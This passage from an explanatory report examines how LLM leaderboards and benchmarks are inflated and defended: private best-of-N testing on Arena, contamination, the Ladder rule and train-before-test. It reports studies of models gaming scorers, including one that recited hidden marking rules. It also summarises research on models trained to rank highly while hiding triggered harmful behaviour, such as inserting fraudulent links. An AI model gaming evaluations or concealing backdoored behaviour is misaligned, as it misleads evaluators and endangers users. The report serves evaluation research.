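The researchers tested the idea on simulated users, based on how Arena's votes on its top 20 models varied with the subject of the question. When users within each group had very similar tastes, the Bradley–Terry top four and top five both failed. When tastes varied widely within groups, the Bradley–Terry ranking passed, since no large group wanted the same missing model. The researchers' methods passed at every list length. The mathematical guarantee for these methods is much weaker than the simulation results. For a full ranking,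 it allows the share of users dissatisfied with the top k models to reach roughly 64/k, which doesn't restrict a top ten because 64/10 is greater than 1.

An arena would also have to collect votes differently. Haghtalab and colleagues show that two populations can produce the same pooled results even though the top three models suit everyone in one population and leave out 40% of the other. To tell the populations apart, the arena needs several comparisons from the same person, and their method chooses each pair based on earlier answers. The number of comparisons needed per person grows with the length of the list, but the average Arena user has cast only a few votes.

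Protecting minorities may also help attackers. If a top ten has to include any model that more than a tenth of users prefer to everything else on the list, someone who controls slightly more than a tenth of the accounts can force a model onto it. The simulations assume that users answer honestly, so they do not show how much this matters. It would be hard to write a rule that rewards the shared favourite of a group of Hungarian speakers but ignores that of the same number of fake accounts.

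*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ranking with a set of winners. It builds on an older method called a maximal lottery, which gives each model a probability. A model picked at random using these probabilities will win, on average, at least half its battles against any other model. In the example with A, B and C, the lottery picks A every time because A beats both rivals, and C's entry makes no difference. If a model has an exact copy, the two share its probability.

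This protection against clones depends on the copy's record being no better than the original's. A copy that has been lucky with its votes has a better record, so the method deals with disagreement but not fully with luck.

Khalaf and colleagues found that the lottery could also change sharply with the mix of users. They therefore looked for the set of models that would do best for whichever group it served worst. When they divided Arena votes into four groups by language, the ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while their version chose a mixture of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. A set of four gives providers less reason to compete for first place, but an attacker could still try to get a model into the set, and the operator still has to choose the groups.

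### What payment adds on a music chart

British chart compilers can give a subscriber's stream six times the weight of a free one because the subscriber has paid. Payment is evidence from outside the chart, and an attacker seeking that weight usually has to pay too. Arena votes are all free. The harmonic method bases its weights on earlier votes and the equal-groups method bases them on the questions, and an attacker can influence both. An arena could charge for votes or give more weight to paying customers, but it would then measure the preferences of people willing to pay.

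The British singles chart limits each lead artist to their three most popular songs, which the compiler picks after counting the streams. If an arena limited clones the same way, a provider could still benefit from whichever copies scored highest by chance. Even a limit of three entries set before voting began would leave an average advantage of about 4 points for a model with a margin of error of 10 points. You-Rank-We-Rank removes most of that advantage by making the provider choose its best model in advance.

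Singers gain less than AI companies from releasing near-copies. Listeners choose which version of a song to play, so a second version may take plays from the first, and the British chart compiler adds remixes and sped-up versions to the same song's total. An arena gives each new entry its own battles, whether or not anyone asked for another version. If the arena could identify clones reliably, it could pool their votes as the chart pools remixes. Extra copies would then make the model's score more precise without giving the provider more chances at a lucky score.

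## What audits of live arenas show about private testing and disclosure

Outsiders can count the copies of a model that a provider enters openly, but they never see the scores of versions that a company tests on Arena under code names and decides not to release. A company can therefore test many versions and publish only the best score, which researchers call best-of-N selection. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused Arena of letting a few large companies do this and of favouring the same companies in other ways. Arena disputed much of the criticism but has since changed some of its rules.

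### How best-of-N selection raises a score

Suppose a company privately tests four versions of a model, and each would score 1480 if Arena could collect unlimited votes. After a few thousand votes each, they might score 1473, 1478, 1482 and 1487. If the company releases the version that scored 1487, readers see a score that is seven points too high, even though nobody cast a false vote.

In general, if the scores vary independently with a standard deviation of s, then

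expected best score = average score + c × s,

where c depends only on the number of versions:

| Versions tested | 2 | 4 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

Versions usually differ in quality as well as luck. Suppose a company tests 27 versions whose true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 5. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 11.2. On average, the best score is about 22 points above the mean, with about 18 of those points due to quality and four or five due to luck.

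The points gained by luck fade as new people vote on the model. The rest remain because the company has found the version that Arena's voters like best. Whether that is unfair depends on whether other companies had the same chance to search for their best version, and whether the version that wins on Arena is also better elsewhere.

### How the researchers found the hidden models

Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most came from Arena's published data, which excludes private models. The researchers therefore collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025, asking the anonymous models which company had made them. They attributed a model to a company if its answers consistently named that company. Because these answers can be wrong, the researchers published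 the models' code names and invited corrections.

The lead authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and their co-authors came from universities and a non-profit institute. Cohere's researchers had complained to Arena in November 2024 after noticing that Aya Expanse, a model they had entered that year, was appearing in fewer battles than commercial rivals. They disclosed all this. Cohere would probably benefit from rules that limited its larger rivals' tests and gave downloadable models more battles, so readers have some reason to be wary of the recommendations. The counts of models and battles are less open to bias, because Arena could check them against its own records.

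Cohere's position also gave the researchers access that outsiders lacked. They could enter test models in Arena and study 197,217 conversations it had sent to Cohere's systems.

### What private testing was worth

The researchers found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images, for a total of 43. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and Reka, a small startup, had one. The researchers found none from university laboratories and concluded that only some providers knew they could test several versions.

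In its reply, Arena said that any provider could submit as many variants as its systems could handle, and that large companies submitted more because they developed more. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Arena also said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all providers could test multiple variants, which a small laboratory reading the old policy might not have known.

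Arena also stressed that it published only the score of the model a company released. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this did not address the main charge, since a company could still use the scores to choose which model to release.

The two sides disagreed most about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. By the formula above, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the larger gain and 27 for the smaller one. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. The objection is fair, because the simulation shows that selection raises scores but not by how much on the real site.

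Arena itself estimated that private testing adds about 11 points to a score after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That figure is plausible if it covers only luck. In September 2026, a newcomer with 2,906 votes had a margin of error of 11 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 5.6. With that deviation, the best of 50 equally good models would score about 12.6 points too high. An extra 11 points would have moved that month's tenth-placed model up to fourth, though Arena called the effect minimal.

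Singh and colleagues also ran a small test on the live site in March 2025. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that can interpret images, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error, around 20 points each, overlapped. With margins that wide, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart by chance about a quarter of the time, so the gap is unremarkable. But a company that sees both scores can publish the higher one, which would gain it about six points on average.

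The researchers then entered two versions of a larger model, both of which Cohere had considered good enough to release. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. If they were equally good, a 38-point gap would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. However, Singh and colleagues describe these as the highest and lowest scores they obtained, so the typical gap may have been smaller.

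### Unequal shares of battles and data

A company that runs its own model also receives every prompt Arena sends to that model and can train on them. Singh and colleagues used each provider's share of battles to estimate how much of this data it received. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, and that these two, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%.

Part of the imbalance came from how often Arena showed each model. A single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in as many as 34% of a day's battles, while no Reka model appeared in more than 3.3%. Private variants also added to the imbalance, as when Cohere went from one variant to three and its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

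Arena said the researchers had undercounted open models, putting them at 8.8% when its own figure was 40.9%. Most of the gap comes from different definitions. Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models that publish their weights but not everything else (29.7%). Together these make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena also said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve visitors' experience. That is a reasonable aim for a website, but it also gives the leading companies more data to help them stay ahead.

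It is uncertain how much this data helps. People often ask the same things, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. A company with last month's prompts has therefore already seen some of next month's.

To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data in the mixture. They compared each version's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model, on 500 difficult Arena prompts called ArenaHard, with another AI model as the judge. They also gave each version MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

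| Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model learned to give answers the judge preferred without doing better on general knowledge. Arena objected that this did not test performance on Arena, because no people had voted. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings closely match Arena's, but training a model specifically on Arena data could weaken that match. A convincing test would enter all three versions on the live site. Even then, Arena data might have taught the model to answer ordinary people's questions better, which is partly what an arena should reward.

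### Models that disappeared from battles

Arena's published code listed 47 retired models, but Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 models without telling their providers. This affected about 88% of the models with downloadable weights, 89% of the fully open-source models and 80% of the proprietary ones. The difference is modest, and Arena has to retire old models at some point, but without notices it was hard for anyone to check its reasons.

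Retirement can also distort the scores of models that remain. The share of Arena's questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that left early was scored mostly on English questions, even if it was excellent at Russian.

Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles between four models on two kinds of task. The first 1,000 were mostly on one kind, and the next 1,000 shifted towards the other. Removing one model halfway through changed the ranking of all four. But the simulated models had extremely uneven abilities, with one beating another 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% of the time on the other. Real models are probably less uneven, so the effect on Arena would usually be smaller.

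They also showed that the scores become unreliable if retirements split the models into groups that are never compared with each other. The Bradley–Terry method can compare two models that haven't faced each other, but only if a chain of shared opponents connects them.

Under the old LMArena *Chatbot Arena Policy*, Arena agreed to list retired models publicly from 15 June 2025. According to its changelog, Arena also improved its reweighting of battles in July, but reweighting cannot add votes on questions that people first asked after a model was retired.

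### The Llama 4 Maverick case

Meta's private tests led to a more serious problem in April 2025, when Arena ranked a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. Meta had customised this model to appeal to human voters, and it was not the Llama 4 Maverick that people could download. Arena said that Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025) and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 battle results for the public to inspect, promised to rank the downloadable version and said it would tighten its policy.

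More votes would not have corrected this score, because the voters were judging a different model. Their choices were genuine, but Arena's readers could easily credit them to the wrong model, much as shirt purchases were counted as sales of albums the buyers had never asked for.

Under Arena's April 2026 policy, a company whose model is ranked before general release must confirm in writing that the version on Arena is identical to the one it will release. It must also publicly commit to releasing the model within two weeks of the score's publication and keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days. If Arena finds that the versions differ, it removes the model until it can test the public one.

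The written confirmation gives Arena clear grounds to act on a substitution, but it does not reveal one. Arena could check for a substitution by collecting separate votes on the released version. With about 3,000 votes on each version, the scores would have to differ by roughly 16 points to be distinguishable from chance. Arena would miss a smaller change this way, but comparing the two versions' answers to the same prompts might expose it.

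### Which recommendations Arena adopted

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. By late 2026 Arena had clearly adopted one of them:

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested, with no right to withdraw it | No. Arena gives the company its results privately and removes the variant |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No. Companies can test several, as far as Arena's systems allow |
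| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No. Arena may retire a model because, for example, a newer or cheaper one exists |
| Choose battles that reduce uncertainty fastest | Partly. Public models usually have equal chances, with some exceptions |
| List every model removed from battles | Yes |

Arena has also become less specific about some exceptions. Its current policy no longer names new and leading models as ones it might show more often, and refers only to adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience.

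Arena has also weakened its promises about data. In 2025 it said that from 1 July it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that anyone could reproduce the ranking. It now promises only a fraction of its data, which is enough for outsiders to check the method but not to confirm that Arena counted every vote correctly.

The main protection against lucky scores is the "preliminary" label, which Arena introduced on 18 September 2025. Arena had first proposed to label a score only if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove the label after 2,000 fresh votes. The rule it adopted is broader and covers any model that Arena tested anonymously before release. But Arena now removes the label after "enough" fresh votes, without giving a number.

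The number matters if votes from before the release continue to count. In that case,

remaining luck = original luck × early votes / (early votes + fresh votes).

A score that is 11 points too high after 3,000 early votes would still be 6.6 points too high after 2,000 new ones. Reducing the error to about one point would take 27,000 new votes. If Arena discarded the early votes after release, the error would disappear at once, but the score would have a wider margin of error for a few weeks.

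Arena does not state in its policy whether it keeps the early votes. It has restarted a count at least once, in July 2026, when it recalculated the scores of claude-fable-5 on four specialised leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena gave no reason in its changelog.

Arena publishes a dataset of past leaderboard scores with their dates, so outside researchers could test how much luck remains in the scores of privately tested models by checking whether they tend to fall after the models first appear. The researchers would need to compare these models with ones that had no private tests, because new competitors can also change a score. No published study seems to have done this.

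### How much hidden testing a lead can survive

Readers usually don't know how many versions a company tested. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore asked how many hidden versions a company could have tested before its lead over a particular rival stopped being good evidence that it had a better model.

Their method divides the lead by its standard error. If the company tested only one version, a result above 1.64 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time between equally good models. If it picked the best of 27 versions, the required result is higher, by an amount that depends on how closely the versions' scores move together. Two near-copies tend to get the same benchmark questions right, so testing both gives a company little extra chance of a lucky score.

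| Assumption about hidden testing | Lead required, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| One version | 1.64 |
| 27 versions, correlation of at least 0.86 | 2.31 |
| 27 versions, correlation of at least 0.56 | 2.68 |
| 27 versions, correlation of at least 0.42 | 2.77 |
| 27 versions, no assumption about correlation | 2.90 |

Yang and Chen first applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a benchmark ranking of downloadable models. They examined 394 leads over the next-ranked model from another provider. Only three passed the ordinary test for one version, so most of the leads had little statistical support even before accounting for hidden testing. The leading model was 2.61 standard errors ahead. Its lead would survive 27 hidden versions only if those versions' scores had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after Yang and Chen allowed for uncertainty in their other estimates.

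Hidden testing may be more of a problem on an arena because each version gets different prompts and voters, so even near-copies have mostly independent luck. Yang and Chen analysed 135,632 public Arena battles and found correlations close to zero between scores from the same provider. The top model's lead of 2.47 standard errors passed the ordinary significance test but would have failed one adjusted for 27 hidden versions. The experimental Llama 4 model was in the top ten, but its lead was only about one standard error, too small to pass either test.

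In the September 2026 ranking, the leader was eight points, or 1.4 standard errors, ahead of the fifth-placed model, which came from another company. That lead was too small to be convincing even without private testing. Its 13-point lead over the eighth-placed model was about 2.5 standard errors, which would still be convincing if the company had chosen the best of about seven independent hidden versions, but not the best of 27. Its lead over the tenth-placed model was 4.2 standard errors, easily enough even with 27 versions. These rough calculations are probably too strict for a model with many votes from after its release, since the company could not have used those votes to choose it. Nobody has published how many versions of any of these models the companies tested.

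Yang and Chen also assume that a company chooses all its versions before seeing any results. Their guarantee does not cover a company that tests a few versions, studies the votes and trains new ones to suit the voters. Meta had 27 variants on Arena over a short period, and outsiders cannot tell whether it chose them all in advance.

Better test design can reduce what a company gains from searching. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied tests in which an AI model judges the answers. The result can depend on which judge the researchers use and how they word its instructions. Asking the same judge about more answers does not remove that error, but averaging over several judges and wordings reduces it. Messing found that designing tests this way narrowed the possible range of benchmark gaming by about 43%, which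 would cut a potential gain of 56 points to 32.

This remedy suits automated tests better than Arena's main ranking, where people already use their own judgment and wording. The closest equivalent for Arena would be to collect more votes from a wider range of people after the company has chosen its model.

### What a mark beside an entry could show

Arena's "preliminary" label looks the same whether a company tested one version or 27. A fuller label could show how many versions the company tested, whether the ranked version is the one on sale, and how much Arena data the company had received.

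If readers knew how many versions a company had tested, they could judge how much luck might have contributed to its score. If each score had a margin of error of 10 points, the best of ten equally good versions would score about 8 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 10. Arena could remove this part of the mark once fresh votes had made the luck negligible. Yang and Chen go further and suggest that operators ask companies for the number of versions and a record of how they fixed the set before getting feedback. The operator could then publish how many hidden versions there could be before luck might explain each lead.

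When the ranked version of a model differs from the released one, removing the entry, as Arena now does, makes more sense than marking it. Readers can subtract a few points for luck, but they can't convert one model's score into another's. A record of the removal would still help people who had already relied on the score.

Data access would be the hardest item to interpret. A company that received a million prompts may have trained on all of them or none, and no experiment has shown how many points training on them adds to a model's score on the live site. Researchers could still use the number of prompts each company received to check whether companies with more data do unusually well on Arena compared with other tests.

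Arena could produce most of this mark from its own records of how many private variants it hosted and how many prompts it sent to each company, whereas the New York Times relies on bookshops' reports for its dagger. The main difficulty would be getting companies to accept the mark. Some might not want rivals to know how many versions they had tried, though Arena could wait until after the release to publish the count. Others might test on their own users instead. That would keep them from raising their arena scores by picking the variant that did best in Arena's votes, but Arena's visitors would lose early access to new models, and Arena could lose business.

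A count of tested versions could also make careful companies look bad. Testing ten versions to find the safest or most useful one is good practice, and Arena tells visitors that private testing lets them influence which models companies release. A mark showing both the original score and the score from fresh votes would be fairer, because a company whose model scored about as well on the fresh votes would have little to explain.

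### Who pays Arena

Arena would decide whether to make any of these changes, and it earns its money partly from the companies it ranks. It began selling evaluations in September 2025, and by June 2026 The Next Web reported annualised revenue of $100 million. Customers receive detailed analyses based on its users' votes and conversations.

This income cannot explain the unequal treatment that Singh and colleagues reported, because their data ended in April 2025, five months before the service began. But it now gives Arena a stronger reason to keep large AI companies happy. Customers pay for the evaluations they use, without a subscription, so a dissatisfied company could quickly reduce its spending.

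Arena also has reasons to resist such pressure. It credits its growth to more than 10 million monthly users, who had contributed over 82 million votes by June 2026. They are unpaid, and some would presumably stop voting if they thought the ranking was for sale. AI companies also have few other sources of a similar public ranking, since Yupp, the only other startup of this kind, closed in March 2026.

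Music charts have a different conflict of interest, because the industry they rank owns or runs them. Rival companies jointly own the British chart compiler, while trade bodies run the charts in Ireland, New Zealand and Australia. The rival companies have a reason to police one another, even if they settle most cases in private.

No comparable group of rivals oversees Arena. A company that suspects a competitor of testing 27 versions cannot inspect Arena's records, and a university that gives its models away has no committee seat and little money for evaluations. Under joint ownership, rivals could demand to see the evidence, though the largest companies might then dominate the committee as well. Arena could instead hire an outside auditor to examine the private records and publish totals for each provider.

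To check for favouritism, the auditor would need to know which providers were customers. Large companies buy more evaluations, but they also tend to make better models, which Arena has good reasons to show more often. For a fair comparison, the auditor would therefore take models with similar scores and release dates and check whether those from paying companies had more battles, more private tests or longer stays on the leaderboard.

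## What experiments show about protecting public benchmarks

A company can raise its model's score on a public benchmark without making the model better at the work the test is meant to measure, even though there are no voters to imitate or bribe. Researchers have measured several ways of doing this and tested defences against some of them.

### How a score rises without the skill

The most direct way to manipulate a leaderboard is to train a model on the test questions. In *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*, Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download, on the 198 questions of a science test called GPQA. The model had ranked 59th on the OpenCompass leaderboard. The researchers didn't submit the retrained model, but they calculated that its new score would have placed it 27th.

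A company can also get its model used to a benchmark's format by training it on similar questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compared a model built for mathematics with versions that various developers had tuned for reasoning. The tuned versions outscored the original by 27% on average, but the gap almost disappeared when every model practised on the benchmark before the test. Much of the advantage had therefore probably come from familiarity with this sort of test. A version that had learned from a much stronger model kept its lead.

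Someone who submits many versions can keep the one that scores highest by luck, as with private variants on an arena. On a 198-question test, the score of a model that can answer 60% of such questions has a standard error of 3.5 points. The best of ten equally good versions would score about 5 points too high if their luck were independent. Yang and Chen measured a typical correlation of 0.46 between the overall scores in one family of five related models, which would reduce the inflation to about 4 points.

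The scoring program may also be flawed. In *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*, a talk for the data company Surge AI, Heiner (2026) warned that models can fool some scorers with unusual text characters. The talk's published summary gives no figures for how much this raises scores.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker of Kimi K3.1, a Chinese model, on computer tasks marked by tests that the model cannot see. In 23.3% of its attempts, the model stated marking rules that appeared only in those tests. When the auditors edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model kept following the old one. A model with information about what the scorer checks can pass without closely following its instructions.

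Finally, a company can run a model inside software that helps it on the test. ARC-AGI-3 is the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 officially scores 30.16% on it, but Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a nearly perfect score for the same model running in Strands' own agent software. Strands ran the test itself, so the two scores may not come from the same games. Strands describes the software as its open-source production kit, so the result shows how much surrounding software can add even if nobody designed it for the test.

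### What open submission allows

Suri and colleagues surveyed 24 leaderboards, of which 15 were benchmarks and nine relied on votes. By their classification, ten of the benchmarks published their test data, and eight of those ten also accepted outside entries. MTEB, which ranks models used for searching text, let people submit scores they had calculated themselves.

The researchers worried less about unfair competition than about a high rank helping someone distribute a harmful model. They trained models to do well on a benchmark while hiding harmful behaviour. The Qwen model that would have climbed to 27th place, for example, had learned to add a fraudulent link to summaries of product reviews. A text-search model rose from 57th of 208 to 26th, although it now favoured negative documents whenever a query mentioned a chosen company. Neither benchmark tested for such behaviour.

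People download unofficial versions of well-known models. One individual's compressed copy of a Microsoft model had 304,000 downloads in May 2025, nearly as many as the original's 316,000. A false rank on a leaderboard that accepts entries from anyone can therefore harm people who don't care which model ranks first.

An organiser who wants to keep the questions public can make the attack take more work by combining many datasets into one ranking. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats each dataset as a voter and examines how many a developer would have to train on to reach first place. In the worst case, no efficient method can find the smallest set. But the researchers could calculate the exact number for any particular collection of datasets, so a developer could presumably do the same. The protection therefore comes from the number of datasets needed, which an organiser can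 calculate before launching the benchmark.

### Hidden questions and secret shops

Suri and colleagues recommend splitting the test data into three parts. A small part would be public, so that developers can learn the format. The organiser would hold back a second part to help detect entrants who had trained on the public questions. The third part, containing most of the data, would determine the score, and only trusted auditors could see it.

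The researchers' own experiments give limited evidence that withholding reference recordings protects a leaderboard. Their altered model fell from 15th to 20th place on a synthetic speech leaderboard that did not disclose its recordings. But they had also trained the model to speak in a slow, sleepy voice whenever it read a certain brand name, which alone could have lowered its score. A better test would train the same model with and without access to the recordings.

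A hidden test set protects a benchmark in much the same way that a confidential panel of shops protected the British record charts. In both cases a small sample stands for something much larger, so anyone who learns what is in it can gain a lot for little effort:

points gained = share of questions leaked × share of those the model would otherwise get wrong × 100.

A model that scores 60% on GPQA would gain about 4 points from learning the answers to 20 of the 198 questions.

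Benchmark questions are harder to keep secret than the list of shops that report to a sales chart. A record label could be on the chart for years without learning which shops those were. But to test a model that runs on a company's own computers, the organiser has to send that company the questions, so each test gives away part of the secret unless the company keeps no record of what it receives. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports top scores only on its semi-private and private task sets, to reduce contamination and tuning to the test. The foundation used the semi-private set for GPT-6, so it still had to trust OpenAI with those tasks.

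A benchmark's funding can create another weakness. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark made by the research group Epoch AI, and both kept the partnership secret until OpenAI released its o3 model. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the questions. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, but other companies had no way to check. OpenAI and Epoch AI could easily have published a written agreement at the start.

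### Replacing the questions

If questions eventually leak, an organiser can keep writing new ones. Lo and Lo made small changes to 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, such as requiring file names in lower case, and updated the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the experiment with two models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

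Both models had probably adapted to the familiar versions, but the altered tasks may also have been somewhat harder. Testing a model whose training ended before DeepSWE appeared could separate the two explanations. If that model also lost 13 points, harder tasks would explain the drop. Despite the lower scores, Kimi stayed ahead, though its lead narrowed from 8 points to 5.5.

A computer can also generate new problems for every test. *BeyondBench* (2025) takes this approach and examines what happens when a developer trains on the same generator. Five models trained on 66,000 generated problems, none of which appeared in the test. All five improved, mostly early in training. Practising on similar problems helped the models even though they could not have memorised the test answers.

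Whether such practice is cheating depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Someone who solves thousands of fresh arithmetic problems gets better at arithmetic, but the same practice makes the score misleading if it is meant to measure general reasoning.

New questions also make it harder to compare scores over time. A model that scored 80% last year may have faced an easier set than one that scores 75% today. The organiser can solve this by retesting the older model on the new questions, if its developer still makes it available.

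### Checking for contamination

Researchers can also look for signs that a model has already seen the questions, instead of changing them. *Benchleaking* tested four base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and was allowed to keep writing after it answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, continued with other questions from the same test, none of which were in its prompt. It reproduced their original order, the official answers and even a spelling mistake.

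The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the answer. ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, while a comparable model from DeepSeek reproduced 9.1% and one from Tencent 6.7%. The researchers then recalculated the scores, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last among the four models.

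This correction is severe, because a model may recite a question that it could have answered anyway. The last column below uses the published figures to estimate how ERNIE did on the questions it had not recited:

| Benchmark | Share recited | Ordinary score | Score with recited questions marked wrong | Implied score on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100.00 | 3.66 | 100% |
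| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.4% | 98.60 | 14.20 | 97% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.21 | 17.21 | 86% |

ERNIE did almost as well on the questions it had not recited. It may already have had the skill to answer them, or it may have memorised them too, but not exactly enough to meet the strict standard. The recitations are very strong evidence that Baidu's training data contained the tests, but they cannot show how many points this added to ERNIE's score. New questions of the same difficulty would give a better estimate.

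A model can also match a benchmark's text without having trained on it. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model given one can often produce the other. All four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of it, and the researchers did not treat this as a leak. Similarly, one of the hidden rules that a Kimi model output concerned the pitch ranges of the four voices in a choir, which the model could have learned from a harmony textbook.

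Dishonest companies could probably defeat this check by training a finished model not to recite. The check also can't show intent, because popular test questions appear on many websites and a developer may collect them by accident. An organiser could follow the New Zealand chart rules on bulk sales and exclude the affected score without proving that anyone meant to cheat.

### Submission limits and the Ladder

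Even if the questions and answers stay secret, the scores reveal some information about the answers. Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction contests, publishes everyone's scores during a contest but keeps the answers hidden. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed how an entrant could exploit this on a test of yes-or-no questions. The entrant submits many sheets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each chosen sheet is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

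By a rough calculation, combining 400 random submissions to a 4,000-question test would produce an answer sheet that scores about 57%. Its author would still be guessing on new questions and would score 50%. The false gain grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so 1,600 submissions would double it to about 14 points.

Kaggle defended itself mainly by limiting how often people could submit. At five entries a day, the 400 guesses would take 80 days. It also rounded the published scores, but only to five decimal places, which was far too precise to hide the clues. After a contest ended, it ranked the entries on a separate set of questions on which nobody had received feedback. This protected the final result but left the public ranking during the contest open to inflation.

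Blum and Hardt proposed a rule called the Ladder, which publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by more than a set margin. Otherwise the old score stays. With a margin of one point, and published scores rounded to the nearest point, five submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Measured score | Needed for a change | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3 | Any score | 70 |
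| 2 | 70.6 | Above 71 | 70 |
| 3 | 71.4 | Above 71 | 71 |
| 4 | 71.9 | Above 72 | 71 |
| 5 | 72.3 | Above 72 | 72 |

After the second and fourth submissions, the entrant learns only that the score did not improve by enough. Someone who submits random guesses therefore gets the same reply nearly every time and has little to combine. Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the published best score is, with high probability, at most of the order of

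(log(k) / n)^(1/3),

where k is the number of submissions and n the number of questions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises this limit by only about 26%. Under Kaggle's system, the error from the guessing attack could grow tenfold.

One version of the Ladder sets its own margin from the statistical uncertainty in the scores. In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden answers, the Kaggle method soon gave badly inflated scores, while the Ladder's error stayed small. When the Ladder was applied to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the top ten stayed almost the same, with a few entries moving by one or two places. That contest had little overfitting, so this second trial mainly shows that the rule does little harm to honest entrants.

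An entrant with several accounts can collect more clues. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test questions needed to keep the error within a given limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts would require about ten times as many questions. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that applies the margin to each place in the ranking instead of to each entrant. Extra accounts then bring no advantage, but a newcomer has to beat the current holder of a place by a clear margin to take it.

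The version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically would almost freeze many of today's rankings. Its margin is about one standard error, while Yang and Chen found that the typical lead over the next model on the Open LLM Leaderboard was 0.17 standard errors. Most of those models would have failed to overtake their neighbours, which is reasonable given how little evidence there was that they were better.

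Submission limits can't protect a benchmark whose questions and answers are public, because developers can test their models on their own machines as often as they like. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that once developers reuse test items while tuning, the top model's score may not predict its performance on new items. Ten of the 15 benchmarks in Suri and colleagues' survey were public in this way.

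### Giving every model the same practice

If companies prepare their models for a test to different degrees, an organiser can try to even things out by preparing all the models. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. For each benchmark, they trained every model on the official practice questions with three different settings, then tested the best version. This left 1,464 tuned models.

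Rankings from different benchmarks agreed more closely after all the models had practised, as would be expected if preparation had been distorting the scores. On average, two benchmarks put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order before the practice and about 88% after it (a rise from 0.52 to 0.76 on a scale where 1 means the same order). Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

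Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, asked whether the same procedure would also discourage companies from tuning to the test in the first place. In their model, a company has no reason to do extra tuning if

cost of overtaking the next model ≥ reward for moving up one place.

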